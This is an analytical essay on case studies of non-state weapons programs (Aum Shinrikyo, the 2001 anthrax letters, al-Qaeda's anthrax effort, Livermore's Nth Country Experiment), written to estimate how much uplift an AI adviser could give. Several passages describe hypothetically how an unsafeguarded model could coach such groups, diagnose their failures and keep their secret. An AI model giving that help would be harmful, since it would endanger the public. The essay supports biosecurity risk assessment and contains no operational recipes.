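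The police did surprisingly little about Aum. In 1989 the group gained legal status as a religious corporation, which brought tax advantages and some protection from state interference. That November, members murdered a lawyer who represented the families of followers, along with his wife and baby son, and left an Aum badge at the scene. The police did not visit the group until 16 days later, after Asahara had left for Germany with several lieutenants. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell from a building where members were releasing biological material. Police took samples, but according to Bleek nobody tested them until after the Tokyo subway attack almost two years later.

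Fear of a police raid still disrupted Aum's weapons work considerably. After police arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, Aum assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. This fear repeatedly made the leaders stop, hide things and start again, but Danzig and colleagues found no sign that it ever made them reconsider having such weapons.

### The results

Asahara ordered the biological program in 1990, after he and 24 other Aum candidates stood for parliament and lost badly. Members produced an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid, most of it harmless growth medium, and released some near targets including the parliament and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and nobody outside the group noticed the releases. One member fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms of poisoning. Aum later resumed the program with a different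 organism and failed again.

Even the number of biological attacks is unclear. Nakagawa told the researchers that the group released its product 20 to 40 times in 1990. He said this could be called 20 to 40 attacks, a single series of attacks, or no attack at all, because the product was not what its makers believed it was.

The chemical program produced several agents. Members killed a man with the nerve agent VX in December 1994, but nearly all the deaths came from sarin, another nerve agent. After failed attempts on individuals, members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto on 27 June 1994, hoping to kill judges hearing a case against the group. The attack injured more than 500 people. Seven died at the time and an eighth died in 2008. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway. Danzig and colleagues give 13 dead and 6,000 treated in hospital. Later counts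 give 14 dead, and some put the number of injured nearer to 1,000. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) gives a total of 20 deaths, which matches the earlier figures for the two attacks. The later figures bring the total to 22.

The chemical program also failed at much of what it attempted. About a hundred members worked on a plant that Asahara wanted to mass-produce sarin. The first edition of the study reported that the plant produced a small amount, but the second edition corrected this, attributing all the sarin to laboratory work. The plant had a serious accident in July 1994 and shut down that December.

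The death toll understates what the group could have done. Members destroyed their better sarin some months before the subway attack because they feared discovery, and later rushed to make an inferior batch because they expected a raid. Aum would probably have killed many more people if it had been more patient.

### Why chemistry suited the group better

Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained the difference when the study came out. CNAS quotes him as saying that biology requires "a hands-on feel", while a properly trained chemist can "follow the recipe". Aum's chemistry depended more on explicit knowledge and its biology more on tacit knowledge. Tsuchiya learned the basics of his task mainly from published scientific literature. Endo also worked from the literature, but his task required specialised training and practice that nobody in the group had. He had studied viruses, but the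 program used bacteria.

Danzig and colleagues accept that Tsuchiya was better at his job than Endo, but they think general differences between chemistry and biology mattered more. Industrial know-how is more common in chemistry, and Aum could more easily find an innocent business reason for buying chemicals. Chemists can also find out fairly quickly whether they have made what they intended, whereas Aum's biologists never reliably knew what they had.

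This last difference probably explains a good deal. When failure is quickly apparent, people can try something else, and their superiors can see the failure too. Without that feedback, a program can spend years producing large quantities of something useless. Aum had only one leading chemist and one leading biologist, so we cannot tell from this case how much of the difference came from the fields and how much from the two men.

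Switching organisms made it harder for Aum to learn. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that experience with one biological agent transfers poorly to another, so a program that fails with one agent and switches to another in the hope that it will be easier is "starting from scratch". She gives this as one reason terrorist groups have usually failed in biology.

### Rank, haste and secrecy

Asahara awarded titles for spiritual attainment, and in 1994 the group set up ministries modelled on a government's, with Endo as minister of health. Danzig and colleagues attribute Endo's standing largely to his religious and fund-raising achievements, and only secondarily to his knowledge of biology. Endo had suggested a ritual in which new followers paid thousands of dollars to drink a vial of Asahara's blood. His rank kept the biological program going despite its failures.

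Tsuchiya had far less influence. The leadership treated him as a quiet junior who supplied technical skill. In April 1994 he objected that the group had chosen an unsuitable method for larger-scale work. His superior scolded him severely, and the group used the method anyway. Tsuchiya attributed this to his low rank and said that the two men who had prevailed over him understood nothing about chemistry. This account is his own and flatters him, but it fits the other evidence about how the group made decisions.

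Fear and haste discouraged testing. Asahara demanded attacks at short notice, and senior members set production targets that nobody could meet. Members who disobeyed could be tortured, and the group had murdered a follower who wanted to leave. According to CNAS, leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara, much as Iraqi scientists did for Saddam Hussein. When the biological attacks failed, Endo blamed the equipment and others blamed the product, and no independent expert was available to settle the argument. Nakagawa tried to test the product, but the result left him with some doubt.

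Aum could not advertise for a specialist, so it chose the trusted believer whose skills seemed closest to what it needed. About a dozen members of the inner circle planned and carried out the attacks and supervised production. Keeping the work within this circle protected the secret but excluded most of the talent in a group of thousands. Danzig and colleagues expect other terrorist groups to face the same dilemma.

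*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says that organised groups can turn information into operational capacity by pooling their skills and infrastructure. They can, but Aum shows that a group may have skilled members and still not pool their skills. In Aum's case, people overruled a chemist who knew better than they did.

### What an expert adviser could have corrected

A capable AI model without safeguards would have given Aum something close to a patient expert adviser on every relevant subject, available at any hour, who wouldn't report the group to the police. It seems that such help could have corrected some of the group's failures but not others.

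The initial choices look the easiest to correct. An adviser could have told the leaders in 1990 that Endo's training did not match the program they had given him, and later that they would lose much of what they had learned if they changed organisms. It might also have told them to drop biology altogether. If they had followed that advice, they would have moved their money and people to chemistry sooner, which would have made them more dangerous without adding to their biological ability. An evaluation that measured only biological uplift would miss this added danger.

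An AI adviser could also have made up for some of the missing staff. When the chemical plant ran into trouble, one of the leaders tried and failed to recruit a Russian engineer with relevant experience. As in a state program, a model could have supplied some of that expertise without anyone else learning of the plan. The 2023 paper *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* similarly suggests that Endo might have succeeded at a task he failed at if an AI assistant had given him tailored instructions and helped him find his mistakes. Bleek thought that the group's ambitions for that work were almost certainly beyond its members, though he was judging what they could do unaided. The disagreement is partly about how much of what Endo lacked was practical skill, which an adviser can help someone develop but cannot supply.

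A second opinion was perhaps the most valuable thing an adviser could have offered Aum, which had been unable to get one because of its secrecy. An outside expert can often help narrow down arguments like the one over whether the product or the equipment was at fault. But Endo's position depended partly on appearing successful, so he had little reason to describe his failures candidly or to pass the diagnosis on to Asahara.

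Advice would have helped least with management. Asahara's followers took his orders as the will of a saviour, and no adviser could have made his deadlines realistic. Aum already had an expert adviser on chemistry, Tsuchiya, but his superiors overruled him because of his rank. They might have listened more to an AI model, since it would have had no place in the hierarchy and nobody would have needed to fear it as a rival. But senior members might equally have cited its advice only when it agreed with them.

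Bleek argues that Aum's biological program had more than enough causes of failure. Even if the group had overcome the obstacle that probably stopped it, it would have faced several others.

As a hypothetical example of how this affects uplift, suppose a program must get through five stages, and its chance of success at each is independent of the others.

| | Chance at each stage | Chance of overall success |
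|---|---|---|
| Weak program, no help | 20% | 0.03% |
| Weak program, one stage solved completely | 100% at one stage, 20% at the other four | 0.16% |
| Weak program, some help at every stage | 40% | 1% |
| Strong program, no help | 80% | 33% |
| Strong program, some help at every stage | 90% | 59% |

Solving one stage completely makes the weak program five times as likely to succeed, but the program still almost always fails. Modest help at every stage makes it 32 times as likely to succeed, which is a reason to worry more about a general adviser than about a tool that does one job. Even so, the weak program's chance rises by only 1 percentage point. The same help less than doubles the strong program's chance but raises it by 26 percentage points. If Aum's biology resembled the weak program and its chemistry the strong one, a general adviser would have multiplied the chance of success more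 in biology but added many more deaths in chemistry.

In reality, the stages would not be independent. A leader who punishes bad news lowers the chance of success at every stage, and advice does little to change that.

### How hard, and how close

Many analysts have taken Aum as evidence that such weapons are hard to make. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argued that the group's failure, despite its impressive resources and high motivation, suggested that the requirements for mass-casualty bioterrorism were considerable. The terrorism analyst Peter Bergen (2026) suggests that American officials who knew the history better might have been more sceptical that al-Qaeda could carry out a large-scale chemical or biological attack. According to Bleek, Asahara concluded from the failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his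 into wasting their time.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's conversation with a former Soviet weapons scientist offers some support. She asked him whether terrorists could make a particular biological weapon, and he said of course they could. When she asked him to go through it stage by stage, he thought of something else they would need to know at each stage, including expertise that no one person would have. By the end, he said he guessed it was not that simple.

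Danzig and colleagues are more worried. They stress how often Aum failed and went back to work. It changed organisms, redesigned failed equipment, and moved from biology to chemistry. Nakagawa believes it would have mass-produced sarin within a few more years. Danzig and colleagues compare the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty and a few are loaded. On this view, a little expert help could have mattered a great deal, because Aum had the time, money and will to use it.

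*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from the subway attack and says that similar groups could achieve "far more devastating results" with AI, chiefly through biological weapons. It notes that some AI systems already outperform experts on tests of virology knowledge. But the subway attack came from Aum's chemical program, and success in chemistry is weak evidence of how close the group was to success in biology. Aum's biologists also didn't fail for lack of access to published information. The paper's argument is stronger if AI can also diagnose failures and coach people through practical work, but written tests of knowledge don't measure either ability very directly.

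In the chemical case the worrying view seems right. Aum had already killed with sarin, and haste and poor management limited the death toll as much as ignorance did. In biology the evidence favours the sceptics, since the group was several obstacles away from a working weapon and did not know which of them had stopped it. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, adds that AI help with planning and coordination also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier. A group that chooses its weapon by what works may therefore never use the biological help a model could give it.

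Even a separate uplift figure for organised groups would not have described Aum, because it had different baselines in biology and chemistry. Danzig and colleagues describe a similar problem for intelligence agencies. Aum would have seemed bizarre and basically harmless to someone who saw only its plans to mine uranium, but skilled and powerful to someone who saw only its chemical work.

One group in one country is also weak evidence about a whole class. Aum worked in the 1990s, under unusually tolerant policing, for a leader its members regarded as a saviour. The case has still had great influence, partly because there are so few others. Reader (2012) found in *Globally Aum* that the group remained the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services and policymakers long after the subway attack. Some of Aum's handicaps would not apply to other groups. Danzig and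 colleagues single out groups with many trained biologists, and groups with a government behind them, as more likely to succeed. Even before using an AI model, either kind of group could have some of the expertise that Aum lacked.

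## The 2001 anthrax letters and al-Qaeda's search for a scientist

In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. The notes inside carried the date of the 11 September attacks and Islamist slogans. Investigators did not know for years whether they were looking for a state, a terrorist organisation or one person, but they eventually named a scientist at a US Army laboratory. Al-Qaeda had spent about two years trying to build an anthrax program in Afghanistan, and there is no good evidence that it ever had a usable weapon. The scientist and al-Qaeda both count as non-state actors, but if the investigators named the right man, he already had the expertise that al-Qaeda was looking for.

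### The letters and the investigation

A few letters did more harm than Aum Shinrikyo's entire biological program. At least 22 people fell ill and five of them died: a photo editor, two postal workers, a hospital employee and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), another 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and the letters contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms. One sorting centre stayed closed until March 2005.

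The FBI and the postal inspectors formed a task force that spent more than 600,000 hours on the case and looked at over 1,000 possible suspects. It first screened them by scientific ability, access to the strain of anthrax in the letters, and links to Princeton, New Jersey, where the sender had mailed the letters. This ruled out nearly everyone. In 2007, after years of genetic testing, the task force concluded that the spores in the letters descended from a single flask of spores that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute in Fort Detrick, Maryland, had created and maintained. Few other people had ever had access to the flask, and investigators eliminated them one by one, partly by judging whether each had the necessary skill. The Department of Justice concluded that Ivins had mailed the letters and acted alone.

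Investigators narrowed this search much more by access than by skill. The task force had earlier spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, who had almost unrestricted access to the strain while working at the same institute. Investigators used the genetic work to clear him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask, and the government paid him $5.8 million for its mistake.

### A case that never reached a jury

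Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence against him. The attribution is still disputed. Edward Montooth, the FBI agent who had run the inquiry, had worried that the lack of a trial would add to suspicion. By late 2011 it had, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Science in anthrax letter case comes under attack*.

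The most authoritative criticism came from a review the FBI had requested, the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with Ivins's flask as the source but did not prove it. Some of the same mutations might have arisen independently, and the data did not rule out other sources. The committee called the link less conclusive than the Department of Justice had stated. It took no view on anyone's guilt because that was outside its remit.

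The FBI replied that science rarely solves a case alone and that the bureau's conclusion rested on the whole investigation, in a statement quoted in Fox News' *Panel Finds No Conclusive Evidence to Identify Source of 2001 Anthrax Attacks*. That is fair, but it makes the case depend more on the other evidence, which was largely circumstantial. Ivins had worked unusually long night and weekend hours in the laboratory around the time of the mailings. Prosecutors said he had given them a misleading sample. The letters were mailed from a mailbox near an office of a college sorority he had been obsessed with for decades.

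Reporters from three news organisations re-examined this evidence in 2011. Their article, ProPublica's *New Evidence Disputes Case Against Bruce E. Ivins*, revealed that Ivins had made available at least three other samples that did contain the telltale genetic variants, which would be odd if he were trying to hide them. The FBI never proved that he made the powder, wrote the letters or drove to Princeton. Claire Fraser-Liggett, a geneticist whose work provided some of the most important evidence against him, said she would have voted to acquit. The lead prosecutor, Rachel Lieber, remained confident that a jury considering all the evidence together would have convicted him.

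The dispute is partly about Ivins's baseline, meaning what he was already able to do. Colleagues who think he was innocent say he had never made anthrax in that form and could not have done so in his lab without leaving traces. One estimated that the work would have taken him 30 to 50 weeks without a key machine, and another said that machine was out of order at the time. The National Research Council estimated that the work could have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months, and it could reach no significant conclusion about the skills of whoever did it. The letters are therefore much better evidence of how much harm a small attack can do than of how much expertise it takes.

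### Al-Qaeda looks for a specialist

The first detailed account of al-Qaeda's plans came from Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who bought two computers in Kabul after the American invasion. The seller said they had been stolen from the office of Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (2009), by René Pita, who teaches chemical defence, and the terrorism scholar Rohan Gunaratna, describes the contents.

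In April 1999, Osama bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, told Atef by email that the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. He may have been thinking of the US defence secretary, William Cohen, who had held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 to show how small an amount of anthrax could threaten a city. Zawahiri had been reading Western books on the subject and had concluded that "looking for a specialist is the fastest, safest, and cheapest way", though the group should also search on its own.

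The biological program started the following month with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Qaeda could spend much more when it wanted to. Harmouch (2026), in an article on terrorism in *The Washington Quarterly*, writes that it paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s.

The first specialist was Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a Pakistani government research council. He wrote to Zawahiri from Europe in 1999 about a scientific conference and a visit to a high-security laboratory. He had failed to get a dangerous strain of anthrax or a vaccine to protect the staff, and he complained about the lack of money. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, Zawahiri grew unhappy with Rauf's results and attitude and dropped him in 2000. Pakistan arrested Rauf in late 2001 and released him in 2003 for lack of evidence.

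*Al Qaeda Aims at the American Homeland* (2004), a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, reports that when al-Qaeda needed a scientist to take over the program, Atef then turned to Hambali, a leader of the allied South-East Asian group Jemaah Islamiah. Hambali supplied Yazid Sufaat, a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps with a bachelor's degree from a university in California. In 2001 Sufaat spent several months trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar airport.

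The American invasion that October ended the work. Sufaat fled and eventually reached Indonesia, where he asked a relative of Hambali's at a microbiology institute to help him start again, but the relative refused. Malaysia arrested Sufaat that December and held him until 2008.

Sources disagree about the order of these events. In Pita and Gunaratna's account, Sufaat replaced Rauf. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer who led the US government's effort to find out what weapons al-Qaeda had, writes in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010) that the two men worked in parallel from early 1999, each reporting to Zawahiri and neither knowing about the other. His account suggests that al-Qaeda was patient and had a backup plan, while theirs suggests that it lost a year relying on the wrong man and then took whomever an ally could find.

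### How far the project got

The most alarming official assessment is the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, a chapter of the 2005 report by the panel President George W. Bush appointed after the intelligence failure over Iraq. It calls al-Qaeda's biological program extensive and well organised, with several sites, two of which had commercial equipment and specially trained staff. Some intelligence indicated that al-Qaeda had obtained several agents, perhaps as early as 1999, and could have produced a limited amount of the one it most wanted, which the public version calls only "Agent X". An official at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center told the panel that the agencies had "entirely missed" the scale of this work. But the panel also said that questions remained about whether the reporting was reliable.

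Milton Leitenberg, a sceptic who co-wrote the standard history of the Soviet program, argued in 2005 that because the agencies had known almost nothing before the war, anything they found was bound to look more advanced than expected. The captured letters contained no evidence that laboratory work had begun, and he thought the Kandahar site was probably not yet functioning when the Americans arrived. He believed that al-Qaeda never obtained a dangerous strain and that it lacked Aum's money and talent.

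The two assessments also draw on some of the same evidence. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the panel concluded from Rauf's letters that the program was further along than expected, yet the letters largely describe what he had failed to get. They revealed a program that analysts had not known about, but that does not necessarily mean the program was advanced.

Mowatt-Larssen thinks the danger was real. He describes a sophisticated project that Zawahiri ran personally, with the aim of a mass-casualty attack on the United States. According to his timeline, Sufaat spent a week in August 2001 briefing Zawahiri and Hambali on his reportedly successful work with a lethal strain. Harmouch also writes that al-Qaeda had obtained anthrax strains and that only the invasion of Afghanistan stopped it. Researchers still disagree about whether al-Qaeda ever had the lethal strain it needed.

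More evidence may not settle this. The account of Sufaat's work comes largely from captured al-Qaeda members. The 9/11 Commission warned that it could not question these men or talk to their interrogators, so it could not properly judge the men's credibility. Pita and Gunaratna rely on unnamed members of an intelligence service for several details. The National Research Council's committee learned late in its review that investigators in the letters case had also sampled an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax. The tests found inconsistent traces of DNA from the strain used in the letters, but no live bacteria. The committee thought the data deserved a more thorough scientific review.

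On balance, the sceptics have the better case about what al-Qaeda achieved. The published documents mostly record requests, plans and shortages, and the claims of success are second-hand. But Mowatt-Larssen is right that the leaders were serious, and an organisation that had replaced one scientist could have replaced another if it had kept its refuge in Afghanistan.

### Two actors under one label

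| | Government scientist, if the FBI is right | Al-Qaeda's anthrax program |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A doctorate and over 20 years of anthrax research | A microbiologist who did not last, and a man with a bachelor's degree |
| Laboratory | A secure government facility | A new site that may never have worked properly |
| Dangerous strain | In a flask under his control | Disputed |
| Money | His salary | A few thousand dollars at first, with more available |
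| Organisation | None | Senior leaders and an allied group abroad |
| Outcome | Five deaths | No known attack |

The label "non-state actor" covers both the scientist in the anthrax case and al-Qaeda because neither was a government. That is useful to a lawyer but of little use to an evaluator. The scientist had a state's laboratory and training but was not acting on its orders. Al-Qaeda resembled a small state in having leaders, followers and a territory where it could work undisturbed, but it lacked the scientific expertise it needed.

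Calling Ivins a trained individual is more accurate but omits his access. An equally able microbiologist who had left the field, or who worked for a brewery, would have had the same knowledge but neither the flask nor a secure laboratory. Insiders are therefore a distinct kind of actor, defined by access as well as skill. Zhang's taxonomy captures this distinction because it scores infrastructure separately from knowledge. A classification based on skill alone would have put Ivins and Hatfill in the same category, although only Ivins could reach the flask.

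The WMD Commission describes a split over al-Qaeda in 2000 between American intelligence analysts who studied state weapons programs and those who studied terrorism. Some of the state-program analysts, who knew the technology, thought the terrorism analysts were exaggerating the threat, because Afghanistan lacked the resources for sophisticated weapons. The terrorism analysts were looking for cruder methods and used a different term for the weapons. The two groups often did not work together. Analysts who judged al-Qaeda by the standards of a state program were less well placed to notice what it might do without a state's resources.

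### What AI advice would have added

If the FBI is right, a capable AI model would have added little to what Ivins could do. He had worked on anthrax for two decades, and without a model he could still rely on his own experience and that of the experts he worked with. The main barriers for people in his position are their unwillingness to kill and the risk of getting caught. AI also does not give anyone access to a laboratory. At the time, the rules let Ivins work alone in the secure suite at night, and forbidding that would have hindered him more than a chatbot's refusal to answer questions.

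Other insiders might gain much more. Laboratories also employ people whose access exceeds their expertise, such as technicians and scientists from neighbouring fields. Ivins himself would be an example if his colleagues are right that he had never done this kind of work. Such a person might lack only one specialism and would have a working laboratory in which to test a model's advice. A model could therefore have given Ivins almost no uplift or a good deal of it, depending on whose account of his skills is correct. Insiders are few, which matters to the argument over the numbers of novices and experts, but each one could still gain substantial uplift.

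A model's uplift to al-Qaeda would have depended on how much of a specialist's job it could do. Zawahiri was reading whatever books he could find and asking Atef to have someone track down more. With a model, he could instead have got a summary of the field in an afternoon and learned what kinds of people he needed. He might also have learned that $4,000 would not buy much.

An AI model could not have done what al-Qaeda wanted from Rauf. A working scientist can attend conferences, visit laboratories and place orders that would look suspicious coming from anyone else. Al-Qaeda was trying to use this professional standing, so it was in effect looking for an insider. Pita and Gunaratna say the program was characterised by its failure to recruit Pakistani and Indonesian scientists who had access to collections of microbes. A model cannot provide that access, however much information it contains.

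Sufaat is the more worrying case. He was committed and willing to do the work himself, and he had some relevant education, but far too little. In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's terms, he was somewhere between a novice and a sub-expert. A model could have answered his questions at any hour and suggested why an experiment had failed before he tried again. It would not have given him Ivins's skill, because practice takes time and some of the experience he lacked is spread across a whole team, but it could have made him a better substitute for the scientist al-Qaeda wanted.

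How much this would have mattered depends on whether al-Qaeda had the disputed strain. If Leitenberg is right that it never had one, lack of access was the main obstacle, and better advice for Sufaat would have changed little. If Mowatt-Larssen and Harmouch are right, the program was short of skill and time when the invasion came, and an adviser who saved it several months might have made a large difference. An analyst estimating uplift for al-Qaeda must therefore first decide whether it had the strain, a question two official inquiries left open.

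An AI adviser might also have suggested easier weapons to al-Qaeda, as it might have to Aum, but the group's leaders would probably have ignored the advice. Mowatt-Larssen argues that they chose weapons for their effect on a particular target, not for how easy they were to get. He says Zawahiri called off a chemical attack on the New York subway because he wanted "something better". A group with such ambitions keeps returning to the hardest projects, which most require specialists.

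Recruiting specialists was also risky, because any scientist al-Qaeda approached could have refused, as Hambali's relative did, or gone to the police. As with Aum, a model could have supplied some expertise without that risk, but al-Qaeda would still have had to approach someone with access.

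## The Nth Country Experiment: an early test of one defined kind of actor

Al-Qaeda was looking for a scientist who already knew the work. The Nth Country Experiment had tested how far capable scientists could get without that experience. Between May 1964 and April 1967, three young physicists at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, tried to design a nuclear weapon from published sources alone. Livermore designed such weapons for the US government, so its staff could judge the result. The experiment measured what one kind of actor could do without AI.

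The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, explains the experiment's name. American analysts had wondered which country would be the fourth to get nuclear weapons. After France became the fourth in 1960, they began to speak of an indefinite "Nth country". In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

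### The participants and the rules

*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) is the main source and includes the operating rules. The experiment tested whether "a few well trained people" could design a credible nuclear explosive with modest effort and no classified information. The explosive had to be powerful enough to matter militarily, so that a handful of them would give a small nation more influence abroad.

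David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, began half-time. Robert Selden, an Army officer who had also received a doctorate in 1964, joined full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. All three had specialised in branches of physics other than nuclear physics. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, though he had seen an exhibit that modelled a chain reaction with mousetraps and ping-pong balls. Selden had studied the subject for one semester. At his interview for the laboratory, he tried hard to show what he knew and thought it strange that the interviewer did not seem to mind how little that was.

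The laboratory took great care to keep its knowledge from reaching Dobson and Selden. A committee of staff answered their questions and supplied calculations only in writing, because a facial expression could have revealed something. Before they learned their result, the two men also recorded what they had known at the start, which buildings they had entered and which remarks might have been hints. They never found out what an odd paperweight in a colleague's office was because they did not want to ask. Dobson noted that none of the remarks they recorded would have counted as a leak if they had come from someone who knew nothing about weapons.

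The committee also volunteered no information. In *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), James Frank, the weapons designer who coordinated the technical correspondence, compares its members to a New Englander who tells a tourist that a road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

These rules made the work harder in some ways than it would have been in a real program, and easier in others. The designers spent a lot of time wording requests and interpreting replies, and at first they put off some questions for fear of looking foolish. They also could not explain and defend their ideas to colleagues, which Frank considered vital. But they could use the laboratory's computers and library, and senior staff at one of the world's best weapons laboratories answered their questions. A small nation's scientists could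 have talked more freely with their advisers, but those advisers would probably have been less capable.

The laboratory had planned for the experiment to take one year. The designers submitted their final report in December 1966, after two and a half years and a total of three person-years of work. According to Dobson and colleagues, almost half of that work went into the report and other documentation.

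### The verdict

Nobody built the device. The laboratory judged the design by calculation, in a hypothetical "test" in April 1967. The committee then gave the designers a party with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club", meaning the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons by then. Dobson later told an interviewer that, according to Frank, the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

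The written assessment was more cautious. Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, checked the design with computer programs that the designers had been unable to use, and got some different figures. They thought confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted.

Outsiders cannot settle how well the design would have worked. The Energy Department partly declassified the summary report in 1995 but removed the main conclusions and, as the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) points out, the whole list of publications the designers had read. We can still be fairly confident that the laboratory thought the device would explode, though not about how powerful or reliable it would have been. Frank told officials in 1968 that the experiment's success was one of the few unclassified facts about it, and a State Department notice called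 the design workable. Given this evidence, the Nuclear Museum seems too sceptical when it concludes from such gaps in the record that the experiment's success remains undetermined.

### What the result supports

The laboratory wanted to know whether such people could produce a credible design at all, and one success is enough to answer that. But one success is weak evidence of how often they would succeed. Even if only one such team in twenty were capable of it, a laboratory that tried a single team would have a 5% chance of picking a capable one. The experiment also had no comparison group, so it provides one observation of a baseline but cannot show how much uplift the designers would have gained from additional help.

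The task could take less than three person-years. The designers chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because they found it a more "challenging and hence appealing problem", and believed they could have finished the other much sooner. Eby and Germain remarked that a government might care more about quick results than about an appealing problem. The designers also kept underestimating how long the work would take, and said they would have submitted an earlier version if they had known.

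Popular accounts made the participants sound less qualified than they were. Stober (2003), in *No Experience Necessary*, a magazine article based on interviews with Dobson and Selden, describes the participants as having "no nuclear knowledge". A newspaper article the same year was headlined "How Two Students Built an A-Bomb", but the participants were three physicists with doctorates, and they did not build a bomb. When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested that they could not. He put the three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and said that the laboratory chose such recruits partly for their proven ability to do independent research. In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's scheme they were sub-experts, with advanced training but no weapons experience.

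The experiment also covered only a small part of what a country would have to do.

| Part of the task | How the experiment treated it |
|---|---|
| Design on paper | The participants did it |
| Supporting calculations and experiments | Laboratory staff supplied the results on request |
| Nuclear material | Left out |
| Manufacture | The rules assumed it would succeed |
| Testing | Laboratory staff calculated the outcome |
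| Organisation, secrecy and politics | Left out |

The laboratory made these omissions deliberately. Frank described producing the nuclear material as the first major technical problem and designing the weapon as the second, and the laboratory chose to study only the second. An appendix to the report estimated what the rest would involve. According to the National Security Archive, producing the nuclear material required plants that would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, including salaries for several hundred people. By these figures, the three person-years spent on the design were about 1% of the labour needed to run the plants for one year.

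For most countries, then, the limiting factor was access to nuclear material rather than weapon design, and according to the archive, access is still the most significant barrier. If a country could buy the material, its knowledge of design and manufacture would matter much more.

The three participants reached a credible design without an AI model, so a modern one might have raised their chance of success only slightly, but it could have saved them a good deal of time. They said that coming up with the right questions was a major part of the problem, and their advisers answered only the questions they asked. A model might also have pointed out what they had overlooked. For people with less training, design itself might have been the obstacle, and a model might have made a larger difference, but the experiment had no such participants and so provides no evidence either way.

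### Could the world forget how to build the bomb?

In a 1995 article, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons depend so heavily on tacit knowledge that the world could partly "uninvent" them. This seems to contradict the Livermore result. If nobody designed or built a nuclear weapon for about two generations, the people with the skills would die without passing them on. The documents would survive, but anyone who wanted a weapon would have to reinvent much of the work. MacKenzie reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

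MacKenzie and Spinardi draw part of their evidence from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program, whose physicists expected designing the bomb to be the easy part. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument, they recount that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too simple. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

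They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories. By then the laboratories had put much of their knowledge into computer programs, some with up to a million lines of code. The designers insisted that these programs only approximated reality and that people still had to judge when to trust them. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a designer with that judgement, and that the United States had only about 50 such people even at the height of the Cold War.

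Later programs provide a third kind of evidence. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took slightly longer to copy it than the Americans had taken to invent it. American officials said that China gave Pakistan a proven design, yet the Pakistanis needed several years to master part of it. One official said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try." Dennis writes that Livermore itself had all of Los Alamos's written knowledge when it opened in 1952, but its first two tests failed, partly because its designers wanted to do something completely new.

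MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. Most of the weapons programs had to produce their own nuclear material, so nobody can tell how long design alone would have taken. The people they interviewed had mostly worked on sophisticated weapons, and some may have stressed the need for judgement because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing. But designers who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to claim their software was enough.

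The sociologists also limit their conclusion to "partly", because people would still know that the bomb was possible, which would encourage them to keep trying, and the nuclear power industry would preserve some of the relevant skills. They could not rule out that someone who took short cuts might make a crude device fairly quickly.

### Why both can be right

The experiment and the interviews concern different stages of weapons development. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden had to produce a design that experts would find credible. Staff in the programs that MacKenzie and Spinardi studied had to turn designs into working weapons and cope with materials and equipment that did not behave as expected. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden did not face these difficulties, because under the Livermore rules manufacture was assumed to succeed.

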